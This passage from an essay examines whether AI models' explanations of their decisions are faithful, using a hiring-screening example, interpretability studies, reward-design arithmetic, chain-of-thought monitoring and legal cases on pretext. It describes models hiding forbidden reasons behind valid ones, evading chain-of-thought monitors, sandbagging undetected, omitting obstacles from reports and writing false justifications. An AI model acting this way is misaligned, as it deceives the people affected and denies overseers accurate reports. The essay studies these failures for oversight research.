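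Ratio = |effect of the control direction| / |effect of the real direction|

and the result counted only if the ratio was reliably below 0.50.

| Model | Rise in answers that matched the expert | Explanations that mentioned the expert | Result of editing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | No clear effect |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | An effect, mostly reproduced by scrambled labels |
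| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | About 0.01% of the effect of changing the opinion, and it failed the rule |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.8% or less | Passed with the replacement edit |

Eftekharizadeh found a flaw in the single pass by measuring the edits. In the smallest model, the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit with scrambled labels, and twelve times as large as the random one. The larger edit may have had a larger effect simply because of its size. The contrast also changed two things at once, because an expert who names a different option also stops agreeing with the answer the model is explaining.

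Eftekharizadeh rightly does not conclude that the explanations ignored the expert. The sentence about the expert was still in the prompt, so a model whose internal copy had lost the information could read it again. The study also chose the layer where the expert's option was easiest to read, not the one where editing it changed the answer. In the two Llama models and the smallest Qwen model, this was layer 2 or 3, close to the original words, so the edit may have missed the information that determined the decision. The study does show how easily an internal measurement can be mistaken for evidence that a model used the information. A researcher who erased a "postcode" direction in the hiring model and saw the explanation shift would need to repeat the test with scrambled postcodes.

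### A self-report that became accurate later

Atkinson and colleagues took the opposite approach and created a model whose reasons they knew, because they had put them there. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had five hidden weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, and the training rewarded the option with the higher score:

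*U*(*x*) = Σ *pᵢ* (*xᵢ* − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where *pᵢ* is the weight on attribute *i* and the fraction rescales that attribute to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a character hiring an accountant puts −100 on employment gaps and 60 on experience. An applicant halfway up both scales scores −50 + 30 = −20. One with no gap and a fifth of the maximum experience scores 12, and gets the job.

The model saw only pairs of options and the right choice for each. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute. It had not been trained on this task, and it could not work out the weights by rereading its choices. It also could not guess them from common sense, because they were random.

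They then compared the weights implied by its choices with the hidden weights and with the ones it stated, using correlations where 1 is a perfect match:

| Training step | Choices and hidden weights | Choices and stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before its self-reports accurately described how it was choosing. A hiring firm that tested those reports at step 1,000 would have found them nearly worthless, but they later became accurate without any training to improve them.

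This pattern is not universal. Gemma-4 31B, another large model, learned to report its weights without the long delay. Smaller Qwen models never learned to, and the reports of those with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices. Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain this.

To find what had changed inside the 32B model, the researchers removed its adapters, the small sets of weights that training had added to each of its 64 layers, layer by layer. In the later version, the learned preferences were five or six layers earlier. The researchers hypothesize that a preference has to be stored early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to access it. An experiment on the 14B model supports this. That model could not report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 layers, but did much better when they trained only the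 first 10, 15 or 20.

Next they tested whether the internals alone could separate faithful models from unfaithful ones. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same new character, but one was built on the step-1,000 version and the other on the step-3,000 version. They estimated how much each part of the newly added weights mattered to the choices and to the self-reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

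Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested them by intervention. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model performed the other. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of their performance. This is direct evidence that the same weights produced both the choices and the reports, as grounding requires.

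The method cannot yet certify an individual model. The two groups' scores overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues warn that a low score is not strong evidence of an unfaithful report. A faithful model with a low score might be what they call a correct confabulator, which states the right weights without drawing on the process that uses them. All the faithful models were built on the later version and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier version, so the comparison alone cannot separate faithfulness from other changes between versions. Most hiring decisions also involve much more complex reasons than a sum with five weights.

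### Training models to describe their own workings

Li and colleagues trained models to produce accurate self-reports. They first used standard techniques to establish facts about a model's internals, then used those facts as the correct answers in training. In one task, the model had to predict what it would output after a particular activation patch. In another, it saw an exam question with a line such as "Hint: B" and had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what.

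They compared Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself with predictions about it by Llama-3.1-8B, after the same training. The table gives the share of predictions that were entirely right:

| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | After an activation patch | After removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

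Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had arranged for roughly half the answers to change. This fits the low disclosure rates in other experiments with hints. Training helped a great deal, and it helped more when the model was describing itself.

Li and colleagues take the second finding as evidence of privileged access, but the hint task allows a more ordinary explanation. Qwen3-8B can predict what it would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, while Llama-3.1-8B has to predict a different model's answer. This gives Qwen3-8B a real advantage that doesn't require access to its own activations. The advantage may also depend on the task, since Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such advantage with edits to ordinary prompts.

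The patching result is harder to explain away, and a third task suggests a reason for it. Models described in words what makes internal features of Llama-3.1-8B active, and a judge model compared each description with an existing label. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and at most 74.1 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 77.0. Success seems to depend on having similar activations, so a closely related model can describe the features as well as the model itself.

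None of this is quite self-explanation, because training changes the model that does the explaining but not the model it describes. In the hiring example, the firm would train a copy of the screening model to answer questions about the original. Li and colleagues say that such descriptions are quick to obtain, but that people must always check them in high-stakes cases with more rigorous methods, such as explicit experiments on the model.

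### Turning activations into text

Other methods skip the model's own account and translate its activations into words. The most detailed recent example is the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It measures how a small change to an activation would alter what the model writes, now or later in the text, and averages this over many positions in a thousand prompts:

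*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying an activation by *J*, then applying the step that normally turns the final layer's output into word probabilities, gives a ranked list of words. These are the words the activation tends to make the model say, on average across many contexts.

The lists can contain thoughts that the model never writes down. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. They also asked the model to think of a sport. "Soccer" was on the list before the model answered, and when they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

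In a further experiment relevant to self-explanations, the researchers split the model's whole internal pattern for a concept into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. So what a model can report seems to depend on a small portion of what it represents. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to how people can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brains adjust their posture.

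Some of what lies outside that portion still affects the output. When the model had to continue a passage about past events, it kept to the past tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lists. The word did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events took place. A well-practised habit of marking down poor districts might similarly shape decisions without becoming available for the explanation. That is speculation, though the researchers warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough to go undetected by the lens.

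The lens has other limits. It can show only concepts that fit in a single token, so "employment gap" would have to appear in pieces. A list containing "gap", "postcode" and "reject" would not show whether "gap" or "postcode" led to "reject". Some lists make no sense, and in roughly the first third of the model's layers most are noise.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on a model that had been secretly trained to make users guess the word "tree" without saying it itself. The oracle revealed both the game and the word.

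But an oracle's answer is itself an explanation written by a language model, and can be plausible without being faithful. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the main problem. Activations carry a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it. If an oracle were given the hiring model's activations and asked why the model rejected the applicant, it could recover the 14-month gap in the CV and answer "because of the gap", as anybody who had read the CV might.

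*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) proposes a suitable control, giving the translating model only the original input. On some of the tests researchers had been using, the model did just as well without the activations. An oracle for the hiring model should therefore have to beat a model that sees only the application and the decision. Its tests should also include rejections that the postcode caused, where the obvious answer is wrong.

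*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method with a built-in check. One model turns an activation into a description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and both learn to make the result match the original. A description that leaves out important information will produce a poor match. But the two models could in principle match well while using a phrase differently from how a human reader would understand it. According to the abstract, the descriptions "read as plausible interpretations" and grow more informative over training. If a description says the model is reacting to a poor district, the firm still has to change that representation and check whether the decision changes.

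### Matching an internal feature to a reason in words

Even a successful patch leaves somebody to decide what the patched feature represents. Suppose the firm finds a feature in its screening model that is more active for the rejected applicant's postcode than for a wealthy one, and that suppressing it turns the rejection into an invitation. It would be natural to label the feature "poor district". But poor districts may also be further from the office, and the feature might represent a long commute. To find out, the firm can measure the feature on applications that separate the two, with these invented results:

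| | Near the office | Far from the office |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy district | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Poor district | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The feature responds mainly to distance. If the policy lets the firm consider commuting, the reason the patch exposed is admissible after all. The explanation that cited only the gap is still flawed, because it omitted a factor that changed the decision. The applicant might also object that a rule about distance still keeps out people from poor districts, but that would be an objection to the policy rather than to the explanation.

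A grader's opinions can affect the choice of label, because there is no rule for when a label fits well enough. A grader who suspects the model of prejudice will readily accept "poor district" where one who trusts the model would accept "commute". Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before measuring the effects of their edits, and the firm could do the same. It could also ask two graders with opposite suspicions to predict, from their own labels, how the feature will respond to applications neither has seen.

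## What happens when explanation grades are used in training

The firm can run all of these checks without changing the screening model. But once it has thousands of graded explanations, somebody will probably suggest training the model on them to write better ones. Training would change what the grades mean, because the explanations would start to depend on what the grader rewards.

### Inspection and reward

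People can use a validity grade for inspection, to learn about a model and decide, for example, whether to deploy it. A training program can also use the grade as a reward, to adjust the model's weights. Suppose that before training, 70% of the model's explanations pass, and the other 30% fail because they openly cite the applicant's postcode. The firm has found a serious fault. If it then uses the grade as a reward until every explanation passes, the model may have stopped using postcodes or may only have stopped mentioning them, and the firm can no longer tell which from the grade.

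This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research applies the law to AI developers in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought). It warns that developers can accidentally train on properties they meant to keep for testing, which can make their evaluations badly misleading.

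Inspection can create some of the same pressure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company evaluates its models' monitorability during training and before deployment. Recording the result does not change the model, but a developer that discards low-scoring versions and keeps high-scoring ones is selecting for the score. The pressure is much weaker than in training, since a developer might choose among ten versions, whereas reinforcement learning can reward millions of explanations.

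According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability limits, and suggests that the criteria for the first limit focus on monitorability. Companies would then have a commercial reason to raise their monitorability scores, which might take less work than making their models easier to monitor.

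### What a validity reward teaches

Suppose the firm rewards the screening model whenever its explanation is valid:

1. The model rejects an applicant because of her postcode. She also has a 14-month gap.
2. It writes several explanations of the rejection. Some name the postcode and others name the gap.
3. The grader compares each explanation with the CV and the policy. The gap passes, and the postcode fails because the policy does not let it count.
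4. Training makes the explanations that passed more probable.
5. The grader never looked at what drove the decision, so the model learns to name the gap and can go on rejecting people for their postcodes.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), carries out step 4 by comparing explanations of the same decision:

Advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

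An explanation with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and one with a negative advantage becomes less probable. If 12 of 16 explanations name the gap and score 1, and four name the postcode and score 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The advantage is then +0.58 for naming the gap and −1.73 for naming the postcode. If instead eight explanations name the gap and eight name some other permitted reason, all 16 score 1 and every advantage is zero, so training does not favour the real reason over the other one.

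A validity reward can still do some good if it trains the decision as well as the explanation. No true and permitted reason supports rejecting an applicant from a poor district who meets every requirement, so the model can earn the reward only by inviting her. This would protect applicants who meet every requirement, but not those the policy allows the firm to reject without requiring it, such as people with less than three years' experience. The model could reject the ones from poor districts, invite the rest, and give a valid explanation every time.

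In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to MARIO, an earlier method that rewards an explanation for leading an outside judge to the correct answer. They argue that this reward favours plausible explanations and may discourage a model from disclosing its biases. Models can also learn to make up justifications when nobody grades their explanations. Exame (2026) reports that in the reward-hacking runs by Chen and colleagues, which rewarded models for choosing wrong answers, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers.

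### Two ways of explaining a rejection

Rewarding reasons that the grader endorses makes this worse. In an invented example, 100 rejected applicants all have a gap of more than twelve months and all failed a bookkeeping test, and the policy accepts either as grounds for rejection. The gap caused 50 of the rejections, the failed test 20 and the postcode 30. The grader thinks the test should count but gaps and postcodes should not.

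The model could follow either of two strategies. The candid one names whatever drove the decision, while the pleasing one always names the test. Their expected rewards per explanation are:

| The explanation earns 1 if | Candid | Pleasing |
|---|---|---|
| It is valid under the policy | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| The grader thinks its reason should count | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Its reason drove the decision | 1.00 | 0.20 |

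Candour lowers the model's score by 0.30 under a validity reward and by 0.80 under an endorsement reward. The 0.30 comes entirely from cases where the real reason was the postcode. The additional 0.50 comes from the 50 applicants whom the model rejected for their gaps. In those cases the candid explanation was true, permitted and sufficient, and failed only because the grader disapproves of the rule.

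Under an endorsement reward, the model can also gain by working out who is grading. It might tell this grader that gaps are weak evidence of how well anyone keeps accounts, and write a few words about reliability for her successor, who distrusts gaps, though neither remark has anything to do with the decision. If the model cannot tell who is grading, its explanations will shift towards whatever graders like on average.

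Rewarding validity does not remove this pressure completely, because graders' opinions still have some influence on their validity grades. If a judge model is biased towards conclusions it rates as true, training will reward explanations that exploit the bias. Still, a firm that insists on rewarding explanations has good reason to leave endorsement out of the score.

### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

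Developers can grade a model's final explanation during training without grading its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that the reasoning text may then contain information that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. The screening model might write "this is a bad area" in its reasoning but tell the applicant only about the gap. Anyone who reads the reasoning would see the postcode's influence.

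If a developer penalises such a sentence, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer giving weight to the area or by no longer writing about it. Redwood Research holds that training against the chain of thought substantially reduces its value for monitoring, and criticises Anthropic for repeatedly doing so by accident.

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models do not learn to evade monitors that read it. They also recommend live monitoring for misaligned actions. OpenAI therefore wants monitors to read the reasoning but does not want it to be used in setting the reward. The guidelines do not cover models in use after training.

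The hiring firm could follow the same rule by giving its grader only the policy, the CV, the decision and the final explanation. It could then no longer penalise bad reasoning directly, but it could still read the reasoning to check whether the model has a problem.

Training can still put some pressure on the model's reasoning when the grader can't see it. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the probability of everything the model wrote before receiving a reward, including text hidden from the grader. Suppose the model reasons "her district worries me, but I can cite the gap" and then cites the gap. The explanation passes, and both the explanation and the sentence about her district become more probable. But if writing about the district makes the model more likely to mention it in the explanation, those runs will fail more often, and the model will gradually stop writing about the district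 in its reasoning too.

Monitors have limits of their own, and persuasive reasoning text may even lead a judge model to miss violations, as Exame notes.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

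OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitors, and that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment evaluations. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

The overview does not identify a cause for the decrease, so it does not establish that training that graded the reasoning was responsible. Greater capability could explain much of it, since a model that can do more without writing has less need to write down anything revealing. An earlier OpenAI study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. It also found that reinforcement learning, at the scale developers had then reached, did not seem to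 reduce monitorability by much. But the study covered earlier models, and the trend since then has been poor. In the tests where Astra followed restrictions on its reasoning text 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so only 1.7% of the time, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra continued the trend and was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, according to OpenAI's summary of its evaluations, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer model was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Rewarding reports that look good could cause these omissions, but so could other things, and the summary gives no cause.

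### Rewarding faithfulness itself

Rewarding validity may teach a model to name acceptable reasons, which are not necessarily its real ones. Cheah and colleagues tried rewarding Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for faithfulness, which might teach them to name their real reasons.

The researchers began with questions such as why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. In their illustration, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When they insert one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Because the word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out. An explanation scored 1 if it followed this rule and 0 if it didn't.

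Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every insertion would earn 0.5 on average, as would a model that mentioned none. The researchers scored the results with the phi correlation between mentions and influence, a measure from Siegel and colleagues' earlier tests.

They also tried a simpler kind of training, in which the model only had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed its decision. With neutral inserted words, the correlation between its answers and the truth rose from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But the models evidently learned to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. When asked to explain their decisions, they still didn't mention the inserted words that had changed those decisions, and often wrote that the words had no effect.

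Rewarding the explanations worked better. For neutral words, the correlation between mention and influence reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If missed influences and needless mentions were equally common, the explanations would be right about the inserted word roughly 77% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, compared with 50% by chance.

The other type of insertion was a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". For hints, the paper reports higher scores, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. It gives the same two figures for the yes-or-no training, which measured something else, so at least one pair is probably a copying error. The best score on question sets the models had not trained on, 0.691, also appears for both kinds of training. The results for neutral words are safer to rely on.

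### How far the habit spreads

Disclosure carried over to new sets of questions much better than to new kinds of influence. After training only on neutral words, Llama scored a weak correlation of 0.18 on the teacher's hints. Cheah and colleagues take this as a sign that it had partly learned a general rule to disclose whatever changes its answer. They may be right, but Qwen showed no such effect, and training on hints did not help either model with neutral words. A firm that trained its screening model to disclose the influence of postcodes could not assume that it would also disclose the influence of age.

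Another difficulty is that training a model to reveal its reasons also changes the model. Before training, the researchers identified which insertions changed the model's answer, and they did not update these labels afterwards. By the end, the word "secretly" might no longer have affected the model's answer, even though the model was still earning rewards for citing it. The paper also describes its final test inconsistently, saying in one place that it uses the trained model's current decisions and in another that it uses the original model's. If it used the original decisions, a high score shows that the trained model can name what would have swayed the original model. The hiring firm would need to rerun its edited applications throughout training, or it could end up with a model that reports a prejudice it no longer has.

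The researchers checked whether the models were gaming the reward. They found no significant increase in copying from the question, but explanations did get shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations make it easier to avoid a needless mention, but they give a human reader less context. Like the earlier tests, the researchers' program finds mentions by word search, so a model could earn the reward by falsely denying that "secretly" made a difference, and the check for copying would probably miss this.

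Even a perfect faithfulness reward would not improve the model's reasons. A model that writes "rejected because she lives in a poor district" earns full marks if that is the real reason. This can be an advantage, because the firm can keep the validity grade out of training and use it only for inspection. Training then encourages the model to report its actual reasons, and the firm can use the validity grade to find decisions that rest on reasons its policy forbids.

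### Rewarding an admission separately

A firm might prefer to reward both qualities, giving an explanation 1 point for being valid and *w* points for being faithful. If the postcode drove a rejection, an explanation that names only the gap scores 1 and one that names the postcode scores *w*. The faithful explanation scores higher only if *w* is greater than 1, so the firm would have to value admitting a forbidden reason above giving a valid explanation that hides it.

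The firm can avoid this choice by asking for two texts. The model first explains its decision under the policy, then writes a separate report on what influenced it, which is rewarded only for accuracy. Admitting in the report that the postcode had an influence does not reduce the reward for the explanation. OpenAI's "confessions", from 2025, use a separate reward like this. The applicant may still receive an explanation that leaves out her postcode, but the firm will know that it influenced the decision.

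The firm can test whether a report is accurate by rerunning the application with a different postcode. This gives better evidence than a judge model that rewards reports for sounding frank, because the model being trained will then learn to sound frank, perhaps by admitting to small faults it does not have. The firm does not need to rerun every application. Suppose it checks one rejection in ten and gives a report 0 points if a check proves it wrong and 1 point otherwise. When the postcode drove the decision, an honest report earns 1 point and a false denial earns 0.9 on average, so training still favours honest reports.

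That changes if the firm also uses the reports to punish the decisions they reveal. If the model loses 0.2 points for each admission, an honest report is worth 0.8 and a false denial is still worth 0.9. To keep honest reports worth more than false denials, the firm would have to check more than one rejection in five, or leave the admissions out of the reward for decisions and fix the postcode problem some other way.

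## Whether a valid reason is enough if it is not the real one

A firm can rerun applications, inspect activations or reward honest reports to learn the real reasons for its model's decisions, but it could save that expense if valid reasons were enough. The hiring policy requires the firm to reject the applicant with the 14-month gap whether the model based its decision on the gap or on her postcode, so the real reason seems to make no difference to the result she should get.

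Babic and colleagues defend a view close to this one. Their argument has four premises:

1. An explanation of a decision promises the motivating reasons for it.
2. Nobody can get motivating reasons out of a complex model.
3. Those who make important decisions about people owe them a justification.
4. A justification needs only normative reasons.

They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain how it works. They compare such a model to paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

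### Tom's place in the kidney queue

In their main example, an algorithm ranks patients who need a kidney and puts a man called Tom low in the queue. Tom asks why. The hospital could run LIME, a popular tool that imitates a complex model near a single case with a simple weighted sum:

score ≈ *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a fact about Tom, such as his age, and each *w* is the weight the tool reports for it. Another patient could get different weights from the same model, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such approximations are at best reliable near the case and misleading about the model as a whole. So Tom could not rely on the weights to learn what influenced the algorithm's output, and they would not show whether his place was fair.

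A justification would address fairness directly. It would consider how badly Tom needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with the other patients. It might also rule out considering his race, whatever the consequences. In one version of the case, Tom is a healthy young black man ranked 57th, and 50 older, sicker white patients fill the front of the queue. Anyone can see that these criteria do not support that ranking, even without knowing how the algorithm works.

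The hiring firm can use only part of this argument. Babic and colleagues want morally acceptable reasons, and a valid explanation doesn't have to give those, so their conclusion about trust does not automatically apply to valid explanations.

They also doubt that anyone should automate justification. They think the facts a model learns from cannot settle which moral principle to adopt. A model might learn what most people think is right, but most people can be wrong, as they may have been about slavery. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that advises a man about his ailing mother, but less of one for a model that applies a written policy, because people chose the policy.

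### Whether anyone can find the real reasons

The first two premises are more convincing when applied to tools like LIME than as a claim about every way of studying a model. The firm needs to know what affected the decision, and it can learn a lot about that by changing the postcode and running the application again. It does not need to know whether its model has motives. Earlier experiments also found that models' explanations are partly faithful and that training can make them more so.

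Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that institutions can explain their decisions without knowing what any decision-maker was thinking. They can show which rules they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike, and who had the authority to decide. This also answers the objection that human decision-makers are black boxes. A hiring manager may not know why he distrusted a candidate, but his firm can still check whether he invited other candidates with the same record to interview.

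Babic and colleagues reply that a bad explanation can be worse than none, because people who rely on an explanation and later learn that it was unfaithful may lose trust in the whole system. This is a strong argument against sending applicants untested self-explanations as if they were the real reasons, but not against testing them.

The comparison with paracetamol is also weaker than it looks. Lazar notes that patients can accept a treatment nobody understands because trials measure whether it works and because doctors usually want what their patients want. But a hiring firm never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done the job, so it cannot easily check whether rejecting them was a mistake, and its interests differ from the applicants'.

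### Why justification does not make power legitimate

The third premise does not specify who should receive a justification or whether they should receive anything else. Lazar asks three questions about any use of power: whether it serves good ends, whether the powerful use it in the right way, and whether they have the right to use it at all. Justifying the decision answers only the first. He argues that even people ruled by a wise and kind dictator have good reason to overthrow him because he is a dictator.

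His example of a failure in the second respect is Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. The system averaged their income over time, a rule it should not have applied. People had to learn which rule it had applied before they could object to it. A separate justification for each debt, written afterwards, could have hidden the problem.

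Lazar also objects to decisions that turn out right by accident. The model that rejects people from poor districts gives the required result for this applicant only because she happens to have a long gap, and it would have rejected her without one. He wants decision-makers to get the right result for the right reasons, so that people are secure against wrong decisions rather than escaping them by luck.

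Lazar concedes that a person who receives a justified decision often has no valid complaint about it. The complaint belongs mainly to everyone else, because a democratic community has a right to know how those who govern it use their power. That limits how far his argument applies to hiring. One firm's accounts department hardly governs anyone, but a screening model rented by thousands of firms has much more influence over who can find work. Lazar makes a similar point about COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending: the head of the company that makes it can influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once.

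### A bribed judge with a sound opinion

Appeal judges review written reasons without asking what moved the trial judge, which lends support to the fourth premise. Babic and colleagues admit an exception for bribes in a footnote, but that exception is a problem for the premise. Suppose a judge takes money to find for the defendant, then writes an opinion in which every statement of fact and law is correct. The opinion gives good normative reasons for the ruling, but nobody thinks the ruling should stand.

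The best reply is that justification can cover the process as well as the outcome, which Babic and colleagues allow for when they discuss whether a coin flip could justify a queue. By their own standard, then, a ruling is unjustified if the process behind it included a bribe. But so is a decision about who gets an interview if a forbidden postcode determined it. Applying the standard requires finding out what happened in the process, and a well-written opinion will not reveal that.

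They could answer that bribery is extreme, and that an appeal court rightly ignores milder influences, such as a former prosecutor's sympathy for the police. Courts ignore these partly because they are impractical to check. Nobody can rerun the trial with the same judge without the sympathy, and an inquiry into every judge's character would never end. The hiring firm can rerun an application with a different postcode, so this reason is much weaker for AI systems.

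Another of their examples shows that justification may depend on how a system works. During a flu outbreak, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first and turns away black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may still justify this result if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not if the hospital's test misses illness in black patients. The rule and the outcome are the same in both cases, so only an investigation of how the system measures sickness can distinguish them.

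In another footnote, Babic and colleagues accept that a narrative is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. A self-explanation can mislead by giving the wrong cause. "We rejected you because of your employment gap" is false if the applicant's postcode caused the decision. "Our policy requires us to reject applicants with a gap of this length" is true even if the postcode caused it. A firm that has checked only for validity should write the second sentence, and should not let the applicant think it has established the first.

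### A valid reason for almost any rejection

A fluent system can search for a reason after it has reached a decision, and a long enough policy will usually provide one. Suppose the policy lists *k* grounds on which the firm may reject an applicant, and each applies to a given applicant with probability *p*. If the grounds are independent, the chance that at least one applies is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If three grounds for rejection each apply to 20% of applicants, the model has a valid reason to reject 49% of them. With ten such grounds the figure is 89%, and with twenty it is 99%. The model could then reject applicants based on their postcode and still give a true, permitted reason almost every time.

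How serious this is depends on the policy. If the rules specify exactly whom to reject, a model has little room to choose. On AskReddit, for example, O'Herlihy and Català's auditor seldom found that the full rules would support both decisions. A moral dilemma with no rulebook leaves far more room, and a capable model can probably argue for either choice.

Babic and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers can produce false justifications, but reply that having to give a reason at least gives other people something to examine. This is true, and it works best when people examine many reasons together. Suppose the policy allows the firm to reject anyone with less than three years' experience, and 200 such applicants apply, 100 from poor districts and 100 from wealthy ones. The model rejects 90 of the applicants from poor districts and 10 of those from wealthy ones, always citing inexperience.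 All 100 explanations are valid. But inexperience cannot explain the difference in rejection rates, because all 200 applicants are inexperienced. The firm would still have to check whether the two groups differ in some other permitted way.

### Laws that ask for the actual reason

For half a century, American employment law has dealt with employers who give valid reasons that may not be their real ones. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), Percy Green, a black mechanic, had taken part in a protest that blocked roads to the company's plant. When he applied for a job there, the company turned him down and cited the protest. The US Supreme Court accepted this as a lawful reason but held that Green must have a chance to show it was a pretext, for instance with evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who did comparable things. Green eventually lost because the lower courts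 found no pretext.

In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper dismissed a 62-year-old secretary and later learned that she had copied confidential documents. It said it would have dismissed her for that anyway. The US Supreme Court assumed that her age was the real reason for the dismissal. It held that the newspaper could not defeat her age discrimination claim with a valid reason it had not known about when it dismissed her, but that this reason could limit her compensation.

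The pretext test remains part of American law, although it has critics. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed the test applied, but Justice Thomas questioned it in a separate opinion.

Courts are more reluctant to question whether a government agency's stated reasons are its real ones. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a rare case in which the Supreme Court did so. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court held by five votes to four that the evidence could support his choice, but a different majority of five held that he had not given the real reason. He had wanted the question from the start, and his staff had looked for a department that would request it. The Court sent the decision back, and the government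 dropped the question two weeks later.

The ruling is narrow. An agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated one, and a court normally needs strong signs of bad faith before it investigates officials' motives. The Court objected in this case because the stated reason seemed contrived.

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give the specific principal reasons, and cannot just cite an internal policy or a low score. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that refuses a car loan because of the car's age must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what this has to do with her ability to repay.

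Even then, more than one list of reasons may be accurate. The commentary lets a lender that uses a scoring system pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of people who only just passed or the average of all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

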